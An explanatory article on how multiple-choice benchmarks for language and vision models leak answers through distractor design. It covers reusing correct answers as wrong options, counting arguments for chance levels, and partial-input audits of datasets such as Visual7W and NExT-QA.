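# Shortcuts in multiple-choice benchmarks that reuse correct answers as wrong options

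## How correct answers come to be reused as wrong options

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. The model picks one answer per question, and its score is the share of questions it gets right. The format is popular largely because a program can grade it by checking each chosen letter against a key. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues note in *BenchMarker* (2026) that multiple choice is standard in tests of language models. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar note in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) that it is also standard in tests of video understanding, where free-text answers are hard to grade well.

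An *item* is a question together with its context and answer options. In visual question answering, the context is an image. *Being Negative but Constructively* (Chao, Hu and Sha, 2017) gives the example of a photograph of a dog running in a park, with the question "what animal is running?" and plausible answers such as "dog", "tiger", "lion" and "cat". One option is correct and the other three are *distractors*, which some papers call decoys or negatives. A model that guesses at random among four options scores 25% on average, which researchers call chance.

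A model that scores well above chance has picked up on something in the items that separates correct options from distractors, though it may not be what the designers had in mind. A *shortcut* is a regularity in the test that lets a model choose correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or more realistic conditions.

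Researchers differ on what counts as a shortcut. Balepur and colleagues imagine a model that is given four options and no question: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. The model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a plain shortcut. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because only the can is easy to recycle, and answer that. They consider the second case less worrying, since the model has in effect answered the original question. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, are stricter about visual tests. They count any pattern that makes the image redundant, whether it comes from general knowledge (a model can estimate the height of a refrigerator without the image) or from a quirk of the test's statistics, such as counting questions whose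 answer is usually "two".

### Why written distractors give answers away

The obvious way to get distractors is to pay people to write them. But writing a wrong answer on purpose is a different task from writing a right one, so the wrong answers read differently.

*A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Story Cloze Test, a well-studied case, to measure whether a model understands simple narratives. Each item consists of the first four sentences of a story and two possible endings. In one item, Karen's new college roommate invites her to a concert in a nearby city, Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. Karen becomes good friends with her roommate in the right ending and hates her in the wrong one.

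The designers had the same worker write both endings of an item, so that a model could not exploit differences between authors. Both endings had to include a character from the story and make sense when read alone. Three more workers then rated each completed story, and the designers kept an item only if all three found the right ending coherent and none found the wrong one coherent. This left 3,742 of the 13,500 candidate items. Simple methods, such as counting the words that an ending shares with the story, did little better than chance, and the best model the designers tried reached 58.5%. They concluded that a model with a high score must have some deeper understanding of stories.

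Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple linear classifier on the endings alone, without the four sentences before them. The classifier used the length of the ending, short sequences of words (with a grammatical label in place of each noun, verb, adjective or adverb) and four-character fragments. It chose the right ending in 72.4% of items.

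The differences it used are slight. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong endings 8.47. Right endings had more pronouns and more uses of "and", while wrong endings more often began with a name and used more negative words, such as "hates". Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, also found more negations in the wrong endings, and more uses of the word "pizza". They guess that a worker who needs a wrong object in a hurry thinks of something common. Schwartz and colleagues suspect that inventing an incoherent ending puts a writer in a different state of mind, somewhat as lying does, though they say this needs further testing.

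Schwartz and colleagues reached 72.4% accuracy using only the style of the endings, far above the 50% expected from guessing. They reached 75.2% by combining the style features with a neural language model that also used the story. The style-only result is often rounded up. For example, *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), which introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a large dataset of four-option questions about film stills, gives 75% as the accuracy obtainable from the style of the endings.

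Better instructions to writers helped only partly. Sharma and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for a revised test. One required workers to keep the two endings similar in tone and within two words of each other in length. The other had workers change a story's real last sentence until the story stopped making sense, without simply inserting "not". A classifier that saw only the endings scored 71.5% on the old test and 64.4% on the revised one. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) later reported 69.1% on the revised test from the endings alone, so a fix that lowers one classifier's score may leave patterns that a stronger one can find.

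Many designers now have language models write the distractors, but this creates the same problem in another form. *SUREON* (2026), which presents a surgical video benchmark, describes two flaws in its first batch of machine-written distractors. The distractors differed from the correct answers in length, specificity, clinical detail and phrasing, and those from a single model shared wording patterns that another model could learn to spot.

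Even distractors that match the correct answers in style can give the answer away, because a distractor written for one item may never be the correct answer to any other. Chao and colleagues, who audited the human-written distractors of the Visual7W dataset, point out that a model can memorise the correct answers in the training data and reject any option that is not among them. The model needs neither the image nor the question to do this.

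### The idea behind answer reuse

*Answer reuse* means taking a question's wrong options, or distractors, from the correct answers to other questions. Every option was therefore written as an attempt to answer some question correctly, so its wording can't show signs of someone inventing a wrong answer. And because every option is a correct answer to some question, a list of known correct answers no longer distinguishes the right option from the wrong ones.

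How often each answer is reused matters, as well as where it comes from. If each item has four options and each correct answer serves as a distractor in exactly three other items, then any given answer appears four times in the benchmark and is correct once. Its text alone therefore gives no information about whether it is correct in a particular item. VCR follows this rule by using a pairing algorithm called Adversarial Matching. The rule also removes the advantage of always choosing the blandest option, since a bland answer is wrong three times for every time it is right. Chao and colleagues call the general principle "neutrality", meaning that a distractor should be as likely as the correct answer to be correct somewhere in the data.

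Reusing correct answers is also cheaper than paying people to write wrong options, which matters for a dataset like VCR, with about 290,000 questions. Reuse turns any collection of questions and correct answers into a multiple-choice test with little further human work.

Several datasets adopt part of the idea. *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, asked workers to write distractors by answering a different question about the same event. In one item, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the question is what Alex will want to do next. The correct answer is "mop up". To write a distractor, a worker instead answers what Alex needed to do beforehand, with something like "get ready to eat". This distractor is on topic and has the style of a correct answer, but it need not be the correct option of any actual item, so the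 method addresses style and leaves the frequency problem unsolved. *SUREON* adopts less of the idea, retrieving correct answers from other items only as examples of the style that newly generated distractors should match.

*QASC* (2019), a set of science questions, takes its distractors from the correct answers of other questions. Its procedure doesn't limit how often each answer can be reused, so a distractor can still stand out because it appears so often. The practice also occurs in current video benchmarks. In *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026), De Vries, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues traced many distractors in IntentBench, a benchmark on human intentions and emotions, to the correct answers of other questions about the same video.

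A borrowed answer has to be wrong in its new item, but an answer that was true of one picture may also be true of another. To avoid this, *QASC* borrows only from questions whose underlying facts are very different, then keeps the candidates most likely to mislead a language model. Chao and colleagues discard candidates too close in meaning to the correct answer. Both precautions have a drawback, because a distractor further from the correct answer is less likely to be accidentally correct but more likely to look out of place.

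### Three layouts

Benchmarks reuse correct answers in three main ways. The most flexible is a *pool*, in which each correct answer is also a wrong option in several other items. The invented pool below has four items with three options each.

| Image | Question | Correct option | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway platform | Why is the man running? | He is about to miss his train. | She has just scored a goal. / He wants to answer the teacher. |
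| Football pitch | Why is the girl cheering? | She has just scored a goal. | He wants to answer the teacher. / The waves washed away her sandcastle. |
| Classroom | Why is the boy raising his hand? | He wants to answer the teacher. | The waves washed away her sandcastle. / He is about to miss his train. |
| Beach | Why is the child crying? | The waves washed away her sandcastle. | He is about to miss his train. / She has just scored a goal. |

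Each sentence appears three times, once as the correct option and twice as a distractor. A model that sees only one sentence should therefore assign it a one-in-three chance of being correct. VCR and QASC also reuse correct answers as distractors, but their pools are far larger, so most items share no options with each other.

The smallest closed arrangement is a *mirrored pair*, two items with the same two options, where the correct option of each is the wrong option of the other. For example, one photograph shows a man pushing a child on a swing, and another shows a child pushing a man. Both items offer the captions "a man pushes a child" and "a child pushes a man". A model that ignores the photographs and always chooses the more ordinary caption gets one item right and the other wrong. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses this design with captions that contain the same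 words in a different order.

In a *retrieval set*, each correct answer is also a wrong option for every other query. The model receives a query, often a caption, and has to find the matching image in a collection. Suppose the collection holds three photographs, one of two zebras, one of a red bus and one of a bowl of oranges, each with its own caption. The zebra photograph is the correct answer for its own caption and a distractor for the other two. With 1,000 captions and 1,000 photographs, every photograph is the correct answer once and a distractor 999 times. Designers seldom choose these distractors individually. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)* (2019) describes the usual practice as counting one image as correct for each query and all the others as wrong, even if another image also fits the caption.

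### The routes that remain

Answer reuse balances the options only as isolated pieces of text. A model sees them alongside a question, an image and other items, which leaves three ways to score well without the understanding that the test is meant to measure.

Some shortcuts use clues that link the question to an option. "She has just scored a goal" is a poor explanation of why a man is running on a railway platform, and the pronoun alone is enough to rule it out. Others use clues that link the image to an option. A program that recognises sand and waves can pick the sandcastle sentence for the beach photograph without reading the question, and a dog detector can answer the item about the running animal in the same way. A solver can also eliminate options across items by treating each sentence as correct exactly once. When it has confident answers for the classroom and the beach, it can rule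 out those two sentences in the other items, which leaves only the goal for the football pitch and then only the train for the platform.

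## What counting arguments show about reused answers

Counting arguments are enough to establish how well reusing answers protects a test against a solver that sees only the options, and how much of that protection is lost when the reuse is uneven. A *solver* can be a large model or a simple rule, such as "pick the longest option".

### Equal reuse

VCR uses each answer as a distractor three times, but the argument for equal reuse works with any number. If each answer is correct in exactly one item and a distractor in exactly k others, a solver that sees only the answer's text should give it a 1/(k + 1) chance of being correct.

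No solver can improve on this if it treats each answer text the same way wherever it appears, whether it goes by length, style or a memorised list. If it accepts 100 different answers in VCR, it accepts them in 400 places and is right in exactly 100 of them, or 25%, whichever 100 answers those are.

In a real test, the solver has to pick one option per item. With k + 1 options per item, its expected accuracy is 1/(k + 1), the same as guessing.

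A fixed order of preference can still score above chance by luck. In the invented pool of four items about the train, the goal, the teacher and the sandcastle, a solver that prefers the sentences in that order gets the platform and the football pitch right and scores 50%. The reverse order gets only the beach right and scores 25%. The average over all 24 possible orders is exactly one third, because each item has three options and the correct one ranks first in a third of the orders. The sentences alone don't show which orders will score well.

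The proof makes two assumptions that can fail. First, it assumes that a solver judges each option separately, but a solver might guess the question from all the options together and then answer it. This seems to have mattered little in VCR, where *From Recognition to Cognition* reports that BERT, a language model, reached 27.6% after training on the options alone, against 25% by chance. Second, the proof assumes that designers copy each answer word for word. If they edit an answer to suit its new item, as *From Recognition to Cognition* describes for references to people, the edited text may not be the correct answer to any item.

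### Mirrored pairs

In a mirrored pair, both items offer options A and B, with A correct in the first and B correct in the second. A deterministic solver that ignores the context receives the same input both times, so it picks the same option and gets exactly one item right. Over any number of mirrored pairs, its item accuracy is 50% and its pair score is 0.

The zero doesn't depend on the multiple-choice format. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for questions with free-form answers. In one of its pairs, a model sees a plot of labelled points and has to give the x-coordinate of the lowest one. The lowest point is at (−1, −1) in the first plot and at (6, −1) in the second, so no single answer is right for both.

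Their proof requires that the two items differ only in the image, that no answer is acceptable for both, and that the solver is deterministic. It determines the pair score but not the accuracy on single items, because a free-form answer can be wrong on both. When Ye and colleagues replaced the plots with plain gray images, their smaller model still got between 2.5% and 10.5% of single items right by repeating a coordinate that was sometimes correct.

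A solver that guesses at random does better on pairs than one that always gives the same answer. Suppose a solver ignores the context and picks A with probability p, independently for each item. It gets both items right with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 25%. Its expected item accuracy is 50% for any p. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this 25% as the chance level for pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large" and its twin ending in "small". The solver has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase.

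A context-blind solver that treats the two items separately therefore has an expected pair score between 0 and 25%. If it can identify the pairs, it can pick opposite options for the two items and get half of the pairs right without using either image.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correct Answers*, measured the deterministic case. They used 48 pairs of photographs, each with a claim about left and right that was true of one photograph and false of the other. When they replaced the photographs with a gray image, five of six models scored exactly 50% and got no pair right. The sixth often replied in the wrong format. In one condition, 9.9% of its answers were invalid and its accuracy was 45.05%, exactly half of the remaining 90.1%. As Ma and colleagues point out, the 50% follows directly from the pairing, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how good the models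 are.

The same arithmetic helps interpret scores on real images. LLaVA, one of the weaker models in that study, judged 53.65% of single photographs correctly but got both right in only 15.6% of pairs. Getting exactly one item right in a two-option mirrored pair means giving the same answer twice, so LLaVA must have done that in about 76% of pairs. Similarly, most models had a group score of 0 on Winoground items whose two photographs came from the same series. Thrush and colleagues read this as a sign that the models always chose the same image whatever the caption, or the same caption whatever the image.

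### What the two proofs do not cover

Both proofs apply only to a solver that isn't given the context. Once it is given the question, an option can fit one item better than another, even if that option appears equally often as a right and a wrong answer. Without the image, BERT's accuracy on VCR rose from 27.6% with only the options to 53.8% with the question as well. Some of that gain may come from sensible inference about what people usually do, and some from cruder clues such as shared words, but the equal-reuse proof doesn't rule out either.

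Pair scoring has the same gap. Elazar and colleagues warn that it still rewards a shortcut that works on both items in a pair. They tested a language model on sentences with so much deleted that a person should not have been able to answer properly. One version removed both nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and another kept only the clause with the pronoun. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written sentences, the model got both twins right in 40.4% of pairs in the first version and 33.9% in the second, compared with 25% by guessing. The mirrored-pair proof doesn't apply here because the shortened sentences still included the word that differs between the twins, "large" or "small".

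Links between image and option can be just as strong. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) calculates their strength in tests of programs that reconstruct pictures from brain activity. The usual test checks whether a reconstruction resembles the true picture more than it resembles another picture from the same test set, so the test set works like a retrieval set.

Suppose the pictures fall into c equally large categories, such as animals and vehicles, and the program recovers the category perfectly but no other detail. In a large test set, a random distractor comes from the same category with probability 1/c, and the program has to guess. Otherwise it picks correctly. Its accuracy is

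(1 − 1/c) + (1/c × 1/2) = 1 − 1/(2c).

A program that can only tell the categories apart would be expected to score 75% with two categories, 90% with five and 95% with ten. A 90% score may therefore reflect only an ability to tell five kinds of picture apart. The same calculation applies to a caption-matching test with randomly chosen wrong captions, where a program that recognises zebras and buses can do well without understanding what is happening in any photograph.

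The proofs also treat items as separate. If a solver sees many items together and knows how the designers reused the answers, its choice on one item can determine its choice on another. The solver's gain depends mainly on how evenly the designers reused the answers.

### Options that appear only once

The invented test below has four items with two options each. The solver sees the options but no questions or images, and knows that every option is the correct answer to at least one item.

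| Item | Options | Correct option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A |
| 2 | B, C | B |
| 3 | C, B | C |
| 4 | D, C | D |

Option A appears only in item 1 and has to be correct somewhere, so it must be correct there. In the same way, D must be correct in item 4, so the solver has answered half of the test without seeing any of the questions.

Items 2 and 3 remain, and they form a mirrored pair. With four items and four options, each option is correct exactly once, so B and C must be the answers to these two items, but either order is possible. Guessing gets one of the two right on average, which brings the solver's expected score to three out of four, or 75%. Guessing on every item would average 50%.

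The leak comes from using some answers as distractors more often than others. B and C each appear as distractors twice, while A and D never do. The average is still one use per answer, the same as in a two-option test with equal reuse, so a designer who checked only the average would miss the problem.

Eliminating an option can also expose others. Once the solver has settled item 1, it can cross out that item, and an option that appeared there and in one other place now appears only once. This can repeat many times in a large test, but elimination alone can never solve the whole test if each answer is correct exactly once and every item has at least one distractor. To see why, we can start at any item, pick one of its distractors, go to the item where that distractor is correct, and repeat. Because the test is finite, this route must eventually return to an item it has already visited, forming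 a loop. If we replace the correct option in every item on the loop with the distractor that led to the next item, each option is still correct exactly once, so the solver can't tell this false answer key from the real one. In the test above, the loop runs between items 2 and 3.

### Why equal reuse removes forced items

A *forced item* is one solvable by elimination alone, like items 1 and 4 above. A test with equal reuse has no forced items, because every distractor in it lies on a loop.

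We can draw an arrow from each item to every item where one of its distractors is correct. If each item has k distractors and each answer is used k times as a distractor, every item has k arrows leaving it and k arriving. We then follow a route that starts with any chosen arrow and uses no arrow twice. Whenever the route enters an item other than its starting point, there is an unused arrow to leave by, because equal numbers of arrows enter and leave. The route can therefore only get stuck back where it began. Cutting any detours from the way back leaves a loop that contains the chosen arrow.

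Switching the answers around that loop gives a complete one-to-one assignment in which the chosen distractor is "correct". This works for every distractor in every item, so a solver that has only the options and the one-correct-use rule can't eliminate any of them. In the invented pool, for example, the solver could wrongly assign the train sentence to the beach, the goal sentence to the platform and the sandcastle sentence to the football pitch, while correctly assigning the teacher sentence to the classroom. This assignment still fits the rule because each item offers the option assigned to it and each sentence is used once.

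A solver can still combine weak evidence across items when answers are reused equally. In an invented ring of 11 items with two options each, each item's distractor is the correct answer to the next item, and the last item's distractor is the correct answer to the first. A solver that uses each answer exactly once must choose either the correct option in every item or the distractor in every item.

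Suppose the solver has a weak clue in each item, perhaps a shared word, that points to the correct option 60% of the time, independently of the other clues. If it answers the items separately, it scores 60% on average. If it knows that each option is correct once, it only has to choose between the two assignments, which it can do by following the majority of its 11 clues. The majority is right about 75% of the time, so the expected score rises to about 75%. In a ring of 101 items, the expected score would be about 98%.

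Real tests should leak less than this, because clues in different items are seldom independent and three distractors per item allow many more possible assignments. The solver also has to see the items together, which a model that answers one item at a time does not. But the ring shows that a solver can get a high score on an equal-reuse test from only a slight link between question and option.

### Answers that cross from training to test

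A solver that sees test items one at a time can sometimes get the same information from the training data. Suppose a designer builds one large pool of four-option items, then randomly puts 80% of them in the training set and the rest in the test set. Each distractor in a test item then has about an 80% chance of being the correct answer to a training item. If no two items share a correct answer, the solver can reject any option it remembers as correct in training.

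The solver rejects options that were correct answers in training, which is the reverse of the shortcut that Chao and colleagues found in Visual7W, where a model could reject options that had never been correct in training. The correct option always remains, and each of the three distractors remains with probability 20%. The solver then guesses among the remaining options.

| Distractors left | Probability | Chance of guessing correctly |
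|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 50% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 25% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives an expected accuracy of 73.8% for a solver without access to the question or image. In a little over half of the items, the solver doesn't have to guess.

A formula gives the same result. Imagine for a moment that the correct option also had only a 20% chance of surviving. At least one of the four would survive with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, and the solver would pick each option equally often, so it would pick the correct one with probability (1 − 0.8⁴)/4. But the correct option always survives, so this has to be divided by 0.2:

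(1 − 0.8⁴) / (4 × 0.2) = 0.738.

If only half of the distractors had been correct answers in training, the same formula would give 47%. If only a fifth had been, it would give 31%, which is still above chance.

The calculation relies on no answer being correct twice. That is more realistic for full sentences than for short answers such as "red" or "two", where having been correct before may be a reason to choose an option again. Almost every answer in VCR is unique, according to *From Recognition to Cognition*, and VCR's designers avoided this leak by separating the films into folds before they assigned any distractors. Reusing answers equally across the whole pool would not have prevented the leak, because a solver that knows the training answers knows the correct answers to most of the pool's questions.

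### Chance levels for two images and two captions

Winoground combines two mirrored pairs in one group. A model has to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Most models do this by giving a similarity score to each of the four image–caption combinations. To find the chance level, we can assume the four scores are independent random numbers with no ties.

If the scores are random, the correct caption for each image has a 1/2 chance of scoring higher than the wrong one. The comparisons for the two images use different scores, so the chance of choosing the correct caption for both is 1/4. The chance of choosing the correct image for both captions is also 1/4.

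The group score requires all four comparisons to be right. The comparisons share the same four scores, so random scores pass more often than the 1/16 expected if the comparisons were independent. Each correct combination has to beat both wrong ones, so the two correct combinations must have the two highest scores. With random scores, each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the top two, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.7%. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (Diwan, Berry and colleagues, 2022) gives the same figure.

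Models can score below 1/6 even if the calculation is correct. All the models that Thrush and colleagues tested did so, and the best scored 14.5%. A model that gives each caption the same score for every image would get 0, because its scores could not match either caption to its own image. As with mirrored pairs, the chance level is the expected result for random scores, and a model with a consistent bias can do worse.

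Joint matching asks for less. It adds up the scores of the two correct combinations and compares the total with that of the two wrong ones. Writing s₁₂ for the score of image 1 with caption 2, and so on, a group passes if

s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁.

With random scores, each total is equally likely to be higher, so the chance level is 1/2. Any group that passes the group score also passes joint matching, but a group can pass joint matching and fail the group score, as the invented scores below show.

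| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Image 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Image 1 belongs with caption 1 and image 2 with caption 2. Image 2 scores higher with its own caption, and both captions score higher with their own images. But image 1 scores slightly higher with caption 2, so the group score is 0. Under joint matching, the correct pairing totals 0.65 and the wrong one 0.52, so the group passes.

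The model errs here by rating caption 2 highly for both images. That kind of bias doesn't affect joint matching, because adding the same amount to both of a caption's scores raises the totals of both possible matchings equally. In effect, caption 2's strong match with image 2 leaves only caption 1 for image 1, which is again elimination across items.

Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether this is a fairer score or an easier test. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue in *Test-Time Matching* that the group score underestimates models, since a model can fail a group even when its scores favour the correct overall matching. Diwan and colleagues give some support to comparing all the images and captions together. They found Winoground items that can be resolved only by seeing both images and both captions, so even a perfect judge who saw one combination at a time could fail.

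But joint matching also lets the solver use the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image, which nobody would know when judging a single photograph. The chance level of joint matching is three times as high, so the large gains that Zhu and colleagues measured can't be read directly as gains in understanding. Suppose a solver picks the right caption for each of two images 60% of the time, independently. Judging each image separately, it gets both right in 36% of groups. If it has to give the images different captions, and flips a coin whenever it would have picked the same one for both, it gets both right in 60% of groups, even though its clues are no better.

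### Larger groups

Zhu and colleagues proved that, with random scores, a group of n images and n captions has a chance of (n − 1)!/(2n − 1)! of passing the group score and 1/n! of passing joint matching. Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

The joint-matching formula is easier to derive. There are n! ways to pair every image with a different caption, and only one is correct. With random scores, each way is equally likely to have the highest total, so the chance of choosing the correct one is 1/n!.

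For the group score, each correct combination must have the highest score in its row and column of the table. Zhu and colleagues derive the probability by integration, but counting gives the same answer. The counting starts with one possible order of the n correct combinations, from lowest score to highest. The lowest must exceed every other score in its row and column, which together contain 2n − 1 scores. The second lowest must have the highest score in the rows and columns of the first two combinations, which together contain 2(2n − 2) scores. In general, the combination in position a must have the highest of a(2n − a) scores, which has probability 1/(a(2n − a)).

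These events are independent, because knowing which score is highest in a larger set gives no information about the order within a smaller set that doesn't contain it. We can therefore multiply their probabilities. The correct combinations can be in any of n! orders, so we also multiply the product by n!, which simplifies to the formula. For two images and two captions, this gives 2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, as before.

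| Images and captions | Every image picks its caption | Group score | Joint matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 and 3 | 1/27 | 1/60 | 1/6 |
| 4 and 4 | 1/256 | 1/840 | 1/24 |

The gap widens quickly as the number of images and captions grows. With four of each, a model that assigns random scores is 35 times as likely to pass joint matching as to pass the group score.

If there are more captions than images, some captions match no image, so elimination helps less. With two images and three captions, the chance of guessing both matches correctly is 1/9 when each image is matched separately and 1/6 when they are matched jointly. With one image, the two methods are identical for any number of captions, because there is no other image to help eliminate a caption.

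## Tests with the image, the question or both removed

A *partial-input test* measures how strongly the questions and images in a real benchmark point to the correct options, which counting arguments can't show. Researchers withhold part of every item and see how far above chance a solver still scores. For questions about images, the solver may get only the options, the options and the question, or the options and the image.

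In the original form of the test, described in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019), researchers choose which part of the input to keep, remove the rest from all training and test items, train a model from scratch on what remains, and evaluate it on the reduced test items. Through training, the model can learn quirks that nobody thought to look for, such as an answer that is nearly always wrong. Many researchers now skip the training and give the reduced items to an existing large model. This takes fewer resources but can miss patterns that only show up across thousands of items from the same benchmark.

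### The Visual7W audit

Chao and colleagues ran all three versions of the test on Visual7W, a dataset of about 140,000 four-option questions about photographs. The people who wrote its distractors had seen the question and the correct answer but not the photograph. The solver was a small neural network with a single hidden layer, a design that had the best results on Visual7W at the time. It estimated how likely each option was to be correct from numerical summaries of the image, the question and that option, then picked the option with the highest estimate. Chao and colleagues also gave 1,000 of the items to people.

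| Available information | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 52.9% | not tested |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 36.4% |
| Image and options | 62.4% | 75.3% |
| Image, question and options | 65.7% | 88.4% |

Chance is 25%, so about two thirds of the network's accuracy above chance came from the options alone. Adding the image to the question raised accuracy by 7.5 points for the network and 52 points for people.

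The network could do so well from the options because the correct answers served as distractors too rarely. The training set had 69,817 items and 19,503 different correct answers, so each answer was correct about 3.6 times on average. If the designers had drawn all of the roughly 210,000 distractors from these answers, each would have been a distractor about 10.7 times. The actual average was 7.2, because a third of the distractors were texts that were never correct in the training set.

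To see how much this imbalance gives away, Chao and colleagues wrote a rule that uses only counts. If a text was correct T times in training and a distractor D times, its score is

T / (T + D/3).

The rule divides D by three because each item has three distractors for every correct answer. A text used as a distractor exactly three times as often as it is the correct answer scores 0.5, and so does a text that never appeared in training. The average correct answer in Visual7W scores about 3.6 / (3.6 + 2.4) = 0.6, and a text that was only a distractor scores 0. Picking the option with the highest score, which requires only a tally of past answers, gave 48.73% accuracy on the test set, only slightly below the network's 52.9%.

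Besides neutrality, Chao and colleagues drew two principles from the audit. Distractors should be plausible answers to the question for someone who can't see the image ("question only unresolvable"), and they should fit the image for someone who can't see the question ("image only unresolvable").

A single distractor can rarely suit both the question and the image. If the question is "What vehicle is pictured?" and the photograph shows a train, the only vehicle in the picture is the correct answer. Chao and colleagues therefore proposed giving each item some distractors that suit the question and others that suit the image.

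### Two ways to reuse answers

Chao and colleagues kept the images, questions and correct answers of Visual7W and replaced the distractors automatically. *Same-image distractors* are the correct answers to other questions about the same photograph. *Similar-question distractors* are the correct answers to the most similar questions anywhere in the dataset, judged by comparing average word vectors. A filter removed candidates that contained the correct answer or were close to it in meaning. They then trained and tested the network separately on each version.

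| Available information | Original | Same-image | Similar-question | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 52.9% | 27.0% | 34.1% | 17.7% |
| Image and options | 62.4% | 27.3% | 55.0% | 23.6% |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 84.1% | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| Image, question and options | 65.7% | 84.1% | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% |

Same-image distractors nearly eliminated the answer-only shortcut and made the image useless without the question. But they created a much larger shortcut, which was to match the question to the options without the image. For example, the options for the question about the train might be "a train", "two", "in the morning" and "grey". All are true of the photograph, but only one is a vehicle. The network scored 84.1% from the question and options, and adding the image didn't improve its score.

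Similar-question distractors have the opposite weakness, as they tend to produce items that can be answered without the question. For "What animal is running?", a model only needs to recognize the dog in the image. The network scored 55.0% without the question and only 2.6 points more with it.

Items with both kinds of distractor have seven options. A solver that sees the image but not the question can rule out the three answers borrowed from other images. Guessing among the other four would give 25%, close to the network's 23.6%. A solver that sees the question but not the image can rule out the three answers of the wrong type, which also leaves four. The network scored 37.8% here, probably because some answers suit a question better than others even when all are of the right type. With both the image and the question it scored 52.0%, so it now gained 14.2 points from the image and 28.4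 from the question. People scored 84.1% on a sample of the new items, against 88.4% on the originals, which suggests that few of the new distractors were accidentally correct. Some were, because the filter rated "lady" and "woman" as less alike than "cat" and "dog".

In another experiment, Chao and colleagues separated neutrality from the other two principles. They kept the three original distractors of each Visual7W item and added six correct answers from random other items, for ten options and a chance level of 10%. When they drew the six from the list of distinct answers with equal probability, the network still scored 39.6% from the options alone, because common answers were still correct much more often than rare ones. When they drew each answer in proportion to how often it was correct, the options-only score fell to 11.6%. But the network still scored 50.3% with the question and options,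 not far below the 60.2% it scored when it also had the image. Random answer reuse can therefore remove nearly all the information in the options alone while preserving most of the link between question and option.

The repair worked less well on VQA, another dataset of questions about photographs. With both kinds of distractor, the network scored 54.4% without the image and 63.7% with it. More than a third of the validation questions have "yes" or "no" as the correct answer, and the only sensible distractor for "yes" is "no". A solver that has read the question can rule out added options such as "red" or "a bicycle". After Chao and colleagues removed the yes/no questions, the network scored 38.2% without the image and 53.7% with it.

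On COCOQA, a dataset of computer-generated questions, same-image distractors left a stronger answer-only shortcut than the original Visual7W had. The network scored 70.3% from the options alone. This is probably because when a photograph had too few other questions, the procedure filled the gaps with random picks from the dataset's ten most frequent answers. A solver could then learn that a very common answer was probably a distractor.

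### Items that need no question

Benchmarks for large models still have the weakness of similar-question distractors. In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) removed the questions from three image benchmarks and three video benchmarks, then tested five vision-language models, which accept both images and text. The models' accuracy averaged 51.57% with only the visual input and options, and 61.11% when they also had the question.

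To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. Choosing the option that best matched the image or video frames gave an average accuracy of 42.1%. This method used neither the question nor any reasoning about what it might be. Much of the models' success could therefore come from wrong options that don't match the image or video.

One of the six benchmarks, NExT-QA, builds its distractors largely by reusing answers to other questions. For each question, Xiao, Shang and colleagues (2021) found the 50 most similar questions of the same type and used the answers to those questions as candidate distractors. They discarded candidates that were too close to the correct answer in meaning, or too far from it, and sampled four of the rest. They then checked every item by hand and amended some options, so not every distractor is an exact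 copy of another item's answer. The procedure does not favour distractors that appear in the video. One item asks what a boy is pulling, and the options are a toy table, the dog's tail, a toy car, sand and a rope. If the rope is the only one of these on screen, a solver can choose it without knowing the question.

Xiao and colleagues tested for shortcuts. Always choosing the longest option gave 21.04% accuracy, and choosing the option least similar to the others gave 18.47%, compared with 20% by chance. A language model trained on the questions and options without the videos reached 43.76%, compared with 49.74% for the best system that used the videos. But none of these tests kept the video and removed the question. Zhang and colleagues ran that test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 62.31% without the question and 79.56% with it.

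Zhang and colleagues also report that more than 80% of items in most of the benchmarks are affected, but they count an item as affected if at least one of the five models solves it without the question. Five models guessing independently would reach 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) with five options and 76% with four. The 84.86% for NExT-QA, which has five options, is therefore less striking than it looks. The share of items that all five models solved is better evidence. It was 27.17% on NExT-QA, while independent guessing would give about 0.03% (0.2⁵). The paper gives the guessing level as 3.2%, which is a hundred times too high for independent guesses.

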